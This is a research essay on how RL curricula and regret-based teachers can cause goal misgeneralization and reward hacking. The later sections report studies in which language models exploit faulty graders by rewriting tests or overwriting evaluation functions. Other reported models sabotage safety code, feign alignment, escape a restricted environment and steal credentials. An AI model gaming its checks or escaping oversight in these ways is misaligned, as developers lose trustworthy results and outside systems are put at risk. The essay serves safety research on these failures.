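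*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that change the distribution of their own future inputs. The paper calls an incentive to do this "hidden" if it exists in the environment but the learning algorithm doesn't normally act on it. One example is a recommendation system that could improve its results by changing which users it serves.

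An ordinary policy-gradient update doesn't reinforce deliberate failure, even when the student has an incentive to fail. If the student averages a reward of 0.9 on easy levels, a deliberate failure has an advantage of 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, so the update makes failure less likely. The benefit of failing comes in later episodes, and the algorithm doesn't credit those rewards to the earlier failure.

The same point follows from the training objective. If the weights of the levels depend on the student's parameters θ, the full derivative of the average return has two parts:

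dJ/dθ = Σ w(ℓ) × dV(ℓ)/dθ + Σ dw(ℓ)/dθ × V(ℓ)

The first sum describes how the student can do better on the levels it gets, and the second describes how it can get levels with higher returns. An ordinary update holds the weights fixed, so it follows only the first sum.

This protection fails if the student's actions can change the level during an episode, because the algorithm then credits those actions with the results. Mead and colleagues' teacher builds the maze while the student explores it. In principle, the student could learn to move in ways that lead the teacher to put the goal nearby.

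An outer selection loop can also favour deliberate failure. In population-based training, several students train at once, and the program regularly replaces low-scoring students with copies of high-scoring ones. If each student has its own teacher and the program compares the students' average training returns, it will copy the student that averages 0.9 by failing on purpose. This can happen even if no single update favours failure, as long as some student happens to fail in this way.

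Krueger and colleagues tested this on small problems where a learner could raise its future rewards only by accepting a lower reward now, although its training objective covered only the present. With population-based training added, learners sometimes gave up present reward for future gains. Learners trained with Q-learning, which learns a value for each action, sometimes did the same without this outer loop. The problems didn't involve a curriculum, so the results show that the mechanism can work but not that students in curricula use it.

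Their remedy was to rotate learners between environments, so that a learner seldom benefits from changes it caused. With a curriculum, a developer could rotate students between teachers or select them by their scores on a fixed set of levels. On a set with equal numbers of easy and hard levels, the student that always tries averages 0.75, while the student that fails every tenth easy level averages 0.70, even if it is just as good at the hard ones.

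## Does a curriculum teach the intended goal?

A student that performs as well as it can on every level can still learn the wrong goal. Even with a correct reward, it may learn a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. If the reward is wrong on some levels, it may learn to exploit the error. A teacher that selects levels with high regret can help prevent the student from learning the wrong goal, but it may also lead the student to levels where the reward is wrong.

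### A mouse that goes to the corner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the example of a mouse that earns 1 point for finding cheese in a maze. In nearly all training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always goes to that corner scores almost as well as one that looks for cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, that mouse still navigates skilfully to the empty corner.

In this failure, called goal misgeneralization, the student stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes it from capability misgeneralization, where the student acts incompetently in a new situation. Training that fixes incompetence can make the effects of a wrong goal worse. For example, if an agent plans with a model of its environment but has a biased idea of the reward,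 a better model lets it plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Similarly, a curriculum that taught the mouse to cross larger mazes could make it better at reaching empty corners.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a video game agent was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated failures of this kind in slightly modified Procgen games and found that more varied training levels could reduce them. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, putting the coin elsewhere in 2 per cent of the training levels was enough in the coin game.

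### Why a good average permits the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if a student can do as well as possible at the wrong goal and still lose more than some amount C on the right one. An example is a maze with the cheese far from the corner. On the remaining levels, which this section calls ordinary, any behaviour that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one.

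Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of real use, and training stops once the student's average return is within ε of the maximum. The researchers prove that if α is no larger than ε, training can produce a student that pursues the wrong goal perfectly and loses more than β × C on average in real use.

The proof constructs such a student by having it pursue the wrong goal on every level. It loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 point on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In real use, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

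For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze in 200, and training stops once the average score is within 0.01 of the maximum. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.005 points on average, so it meets this condition. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90 per cent of real mazes and the mouse loses 0.8 points in each, it loses 0.72 points on average in real mazes.

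The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Whether training produces a corner-seeking or a cheese-seeking mouse also depends on which behaviour the network learns more easily, and the proof leaves that out.

### Why a small worst-case regret does not

The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0.8 in a maze where the cheese is elsewhere, no matter how rare such mazes are in training. A teacher that selects the highest-regret levels would keep choosing those mazes until the mouse learned to look for cheese.

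Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a student whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best possible average return on any mix of levels. If the student can see which level it is in, that minimum is zero, so a student within ε of it loses at most ε on each level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mix. With ε = 0.01, the student can't pursue the wrong goal on any level where doing so would lose it more than 0.01 points.

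If the teacher finds levels whose regret is close to, but below, the maximum, the bound worsens in proportion to the shortfall. The bound also weakens when levels hide information the student needs, because some regret is then unavoidable, as in the identical T-shaped mazes described earlier.

A worst-case teacher gives no such protection, because it can keep serving mazes that offer little or no reward to anyone.

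Learnability could also miss the problem. If the mouse runs straight to the corner and never finds cheese placed elsewhere, its success rate p in those mazes is 0, so their learnability, p(1 − p), is also 0. The teacher would ignore the mazes where the mouse pursues the wrong goal most consistently. If the mouse came across the cheese one time in ten, learnability would be 0.09 and the teacher might pick the maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test learnability, but they think it may help to the extent that it leads to practice on distinguishing levels.

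The theorem doesn't require anyone to know the wrong goal in advance, but it assumes that the teacher can present levels that distinguish that goal from the intended one, and that the reward is reliable on those levels.

### Three grid worlds

The researchers tested these ideas with students that could see the whole of a 15 by 15 grid:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the wrong goal is to reach the top-left corner.
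- In Cheese on a Dish, the maze also contains a dish, and the wrong goal is to reach the dish. On ordinary levels the cheese is on it.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys wastes time collecting more than it needs.

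They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying training distribution from 0.001 to 10 per cent, then tested each student on 256 distinguishing levels. They compared domain randomization with Robust PLR, which replays levels with high estimated regret, and ACCEL, which also edits them.

Domain randomization taught the right goal only when distinguishing levels made up at least about 10 per cent of the training levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1 per cent in Cheese on a Dish. Below those thresholds, the students still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the wrong goal in the test, so they had learned to navigate. The researchers tried training for much longer in one environment, Cheese on a Dish, and it helped only slightly.

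In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods taught the intended goal when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. The teachers usually presented distinguishing levels much more often than those levels occur in the underlying distribution, which is the mechanism the theorem relies on.

The result depended heavily on how the teacher measured regret. One version estimated it as the student's highest return so far on a level minus its current average return on that level. Another calculated exact regret with an algorithm that solved each maze. Students trained by ACCEL with exact regret learned the intended goal in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Robust PLR with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall.

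Robust PLR can replay a distinguishing level only after drawing one at random. ACCEL can also store edited copies of levels, but in the main experiments the edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL sometimes taught the right goal even though the underlying distribution contained no distinguishing levels. A designer who lets the teacher move the cheese may therefore not need to know that its position matters.

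Students can also learn something in between the two goals. The researchers tested one student from each training method on a single maze layout, with the cheese in 122 different positions. With better teachers or more distinguishing levels, the mouse found the cheese in more positions. So a mouse that passes a few tests with the cheese away from the corner may still not have learned the intended goal.

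### When the teacher underestimates regret

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. The teacher chose distinguishing levels no more often than chance, so students got little of the practice that would have corrected them.

The likely cause is that the estimate relies on the student's past successes. Suppose each chest is worth 1 point. On a distinguishing level with 3 chests, the student wastes time on keys and always opens one chest. Its highest and average returns are both 1, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is about 2. On an ordinary level, it once opened 3 chests with its 3 keys but averages 2, so its estimated regret is 1 and the teacher picks this level instead.

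Chests are rarer on distinguishing levels, so the student is less likely to get a high return there by luck, and the teacher has less chance to discover the error. This hurt ACCEL more than Robust PLR. The researchers suggest that ACCEL's greater freedom to change levels let it follow the misleading estimates further.

The same difficulty could arise with cheese, because estimated regret is also 0 in any maze where the mouse has never found the cheese. The theorem's guarantee against learning the wrong goal holds only if the teacher can detect the reward the student is missing.

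### What if the grader pays for an exploit?

In the cases discussed so far, the reward has been correct on every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly the rare situations their method seeks out. Designers are likely to check common levels more carefully than rare ones.

Suppose the intended solution to each coding problem earns 1 point, but on one problem a bug in the grader pays 10 points for an exploit. The teacher calculates regret from the points that the grader pays:

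| Student's behaviour | Points | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| intended solution on the faulty level | 1 | 9 |
| exploit on the faulty level | 10 | 0 |
| failure on a sound level | 0 | 1 |
| intended solution on a sound level | 1 | 0 |

A student that doesn't exploit the fault has a regret of 9 on the faulty level, which is higher than its regret could be on any level without a fault. A teacher that measured regret exactly would keep choosing that level until the student learned the exploit, then move on to the next faulty level.

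A regret teacher makes rare levels matter in training whether their reward is right or wrong, so the theorem that protected the mouse from learning the wrong goal now favours the exploit. To keep its regret within 0.01 of the minimum, a student has to use the exploit at least 99.9 per cent of the time on the faulty level. Under domain randomization, if one level in 1,000 is faulty, a student that never uses the exploit loses only 0.009 points on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could therefore produce such a student, just as it could produce a mouse with the wrong goal.

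This is a deduction from the definition of regret, not an experimental result. Practical teachers would behave somewhat differently because they estimate regret from what students have done. Before any student finds the exploit, the highest return on the faulty level is 1, so a student that solves the level as intended has an estimated regret of 0. Once a student uses the exploit by accident, even a single time, the estimate can jump to almost 9. Robust PLR would then give the level a high priority, and ACCEL would make edited copies that might contain the same bug. In PAIRED, the second student could find the exploit, and the teacher would then be rewarded for building similar levels.

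A score of 10 where the maximum should be 1 is easy to notice, and a developer could cap it. The problem is harder to notice with a pass/fail grader that gives 1 point for either a correct solution or an exploit. A student that doesn't use the exploit has zero regret if it can solve the level correctly. If it can't, its regret is 1, because the exploit would have scored 1. A level with no correct solution therefore has the same regret as a solvable level that is still too hard for the student, so regret no longer filters out impossible levels.

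A teacher that uses learnability would also select such a level. If the student never solves the problem but finds the exploit in half its attempts, learnability is highest. As the student masters the exploit, p approaches 1 and the teacher stops selecting the level. By then the student has learned the exploit and may use it elsewhere.

Exploitable levels are common enough to matter. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that a language model and human auditors found successful exploits in 409 environments, or 22 per cent of the tasks they audited. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, 47 of 89 environments had at least one exploit.

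Harder levels also seem to encourage exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five language models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, at five difficulty levels each. The models could cheat by using a hidden solution or a bug in the game. In most cases, they cheated more as the puzzles got harder. Each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten trials, and the models weren't learning during the test. Still, the result suggests a risk for any curriculum that moves students to levels they can rarely solve honestly.

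### Does the order of tasks affect when exploits take over?

No experiment described here trains a student with both a regret teacher and a faulty grader. The closest is *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which varied the order of coding problems. It trained small Qwen models with GRPO on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and added one of two loopholes.

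In the "overwrite" version, the prompt names run_tests() as the function that will evaluate the solution but doesn't show its code. The model can write its own run_tests(), which the grader accepts. In the "lazy" version, the prompt includes a few example tests, and the model can write a program that returns only their expected answers. A program earns 0.5 points if it compiles and another 3 if it passes either the full tests or the loophole's weaker check.

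The researchers recorded 325 training runs and noted the onset of hacking, which they define as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploited the grader. A model that hacked more often before training didn't always reach this point sooner. Onset also depended on the learning rate, the order of problems and the number of attempts per problem. More attempts made onset earlier, presumably because the model was more likely to come across a rare exploit. Developers often add attempts when a model seldom finds a correct answer, and this can also make hacking start sooner.

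Because full runs are expensive, Deng and colleagues built a simulator of the process. For each problem, it tracks the probability that an attempt is correct, a hack or something else. It learns from a few real runs how a success on one problem changes these probabilities on all the others. They used it to screen possible curricula and picked four hand-designed ones that it predicted would delay hacking.

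They then tested those four in real training runs against four simpler orders: random, easy problems first, and problems prone to hacking placed either early or late. On average, onset came 96.6 per cent later with the four selected curricula. Before onset, models trained on them also wrote honest, correct solutions 4.7 per cent more often in relative terms. The easy-first order led to an earlier onset than many of the others.

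Deng and colleagues suggest that an easy-first order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few honest successes remain to compete with the exploits. The formula for GRPO's advantage supports this. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, all of which compile, and one is a hack:

| Correct attempts | Hacks | Failures | Advantage of the hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.77 |
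| 0 | 1 | 7 | 2.65 |

On the easier problem, correct solutions earn the same reward as the hack, which raises the average reward and reduces the hack's advantage. On the harder problem, only the hack earns the reward, so training reinforces it more than three times as strongly.

The experiment shows that a curriculum can change how soon exploits take over, even when the reward and the set of problems stay the same. The curricula were fixed orders, so it doesn't show that a regret or learnability teacher would make exploits take over sooner. The selected orders only delayed the hacking, so a developer would still have to repair the grader or stop training when hacking took over.

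### Can varied levels expose an exploit?

An exploit that works on one level may fail on another. If a curriculum includes both levels, the student can learn that the exploit is unreliable, just as a mouse learns that the cheese isn't always in the corner.

Suppose a pass/fail grader has a bug on some levels, and a student can solve every level honestly but can't tell which levels have the bug. The student earns 1 point on every level if it solves them honestly, but if it tries the exploit everywhere, it earns 1 on levels with the bug and 0 on the rest. Honesty therefore earns more as long as some levels lack the bug, and a regret teacher would give those levels to any student that relied on the exploit.

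The argument fails if the student can identify the faulty levels, for instance by reading the grader's code. It can then reach zero regret on every level by exploiting the faulty ones and solving the rest as intended, so more varied levels would teach it when to use the exploit.

It also fails if the exploit earns a higher score than honest work. Suppose exploiting the bug scores 10 points and the student again can't tell which levels have it. If the student tries the exploit with probability q, its regret is 9(1 − q) on faulty levels and q on sound ones. The larger of the two is smallest when q is 0.9, so the minimax regret student tries the exploit nine times in ten. This holds however rare the faulty levels are. If they make up one level in 1,000, that student averages about 0.11 points, compared with 1 for an honest student, even as scored by the faulty grader.

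The evidence that variety helps comes mainly from experiments with a correct reward, such as those with the coin and the cheese. There, extra levels gave the student accurate information about the goal, which a new level with the same faulty grader doesn't do.

*Gaia2* (2026) describes an exploit that worked in one family of tasks. Its developers trained an agent with a grader that used a language model to judge parts of the agent's actions. In search tasks, which require only one action that changes anything, the agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into that action. The code overwhelmed the judge, which then accepted wrong answers. The developers stopped this by adding a check on the style of the agent's output to the grader, rather than relying on other tasks to correct the agent.

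*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reports that a single task can contain several exploits, so blocking one may leave others open. Its remedy is to search for exploits repeatedly and fix the grader after each discovery. A regret teacher could help with that search if developers inspected the levels it chose most often before letting a student train on them.

Practice on varied exploits may also teach a model to look for new ones. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI fine-tuned language models on examples of some exploits and tested them on 13 types absent from training. When told to look for the new exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B found about 35 per cent of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 per cent of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL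 Training* similarly found that exploits could transfer to other tasks, but only to a limited extent. In several cases, exploits persisted more when models had learned them through reinforcement learning than by imitation.

### What else do models learn from exploits?

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models that had learned to exploit graders in the company's own coding environments. In unrelated tests, these models cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged code for safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims, according to *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026).

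In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. In one version, the prompt described the exploits but told the models not to use them. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents about the exploits.

All four models learned to hack in most runs when the exploits were in the prompt. With the documents alone, both Olmo models still did, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The highest overall misalignment score in these two versions was 12.8 per cent, for a small Olmo model. Much of that came from one test, Frame Colleague, where the model misbehaved 65 per cent of the time. The documents raised two models' scores before any reinforcement learning, so learned exploits don't explain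 all the misbehaviour.

In later work at Anthropic, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, the size of Claude Opus, on 80 production environments they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside computer systems to get an answer key. The model they started from never carried out unauthorized attacks in these tests. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward.

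The trained model seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader and no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. It seems to have learned to pursue success on the current task by any means. This resembles goal misgeneralization, except that the faulty rewards had taught it this goal. Ordinary behavioural tests could easily miss the problem.

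Qi and colleagues deliberately concentrated training on exploitable environments, to imitate a training run whose developers had made little effort to prevent hacking. If the deduction about faulty graders is right, a regret teacher could concentrate training in a similar way by accident. The experiment did not use a regret teacher, but it suggests how serious the consequences could be for a capable model.

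Khalifa and colleagues studied the spread of exploits in a simpler setting. Their models had to solve Countdown number puzzles and received two files, one for the solution and one for the test. A model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the numbers in the problem, or rewriting the test so that it always passed. The researchers also checked every answer against the original problem, but did not use the result in training.

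Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained with reinforcement learning alone. Several of the others learned to cheat during reinforcement learning after first being trained to imitate about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. All of these solutions had passed the test, but 1.2 per cent had done so by cheating. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, went on to cheat on more than 96 per cent of problems and became worse at solving them honestly. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the same solutions but hardly cheated.

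The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. The table shows what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats.

| Model | Before training | After imitation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |

The models cheated differently in the two settings. In training, Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test, but on HumanEval the models copied expected answers into the program. This suggests that the models had learned more than one specific trick.

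Removing the cheats from the imitation data worked best. The model then almost never cheated during reinforcement learning, even though it could still have rewritten the test, and it solved about 78 per cent of the problems. A penalty for changing the files also reduced cheating, and its strongest version lowered the rate on HumanEval from 38 to 15 per cent. Such a penalty is itself an auxiliary reward, and it works only if the developer can detect the exploit. Detection was easy here because a program could compare the files before and after. Deng and colleagues warn that when detection depends on a monitor that judges the model's behaviour, a penalty may teach the model to hide its exploits.
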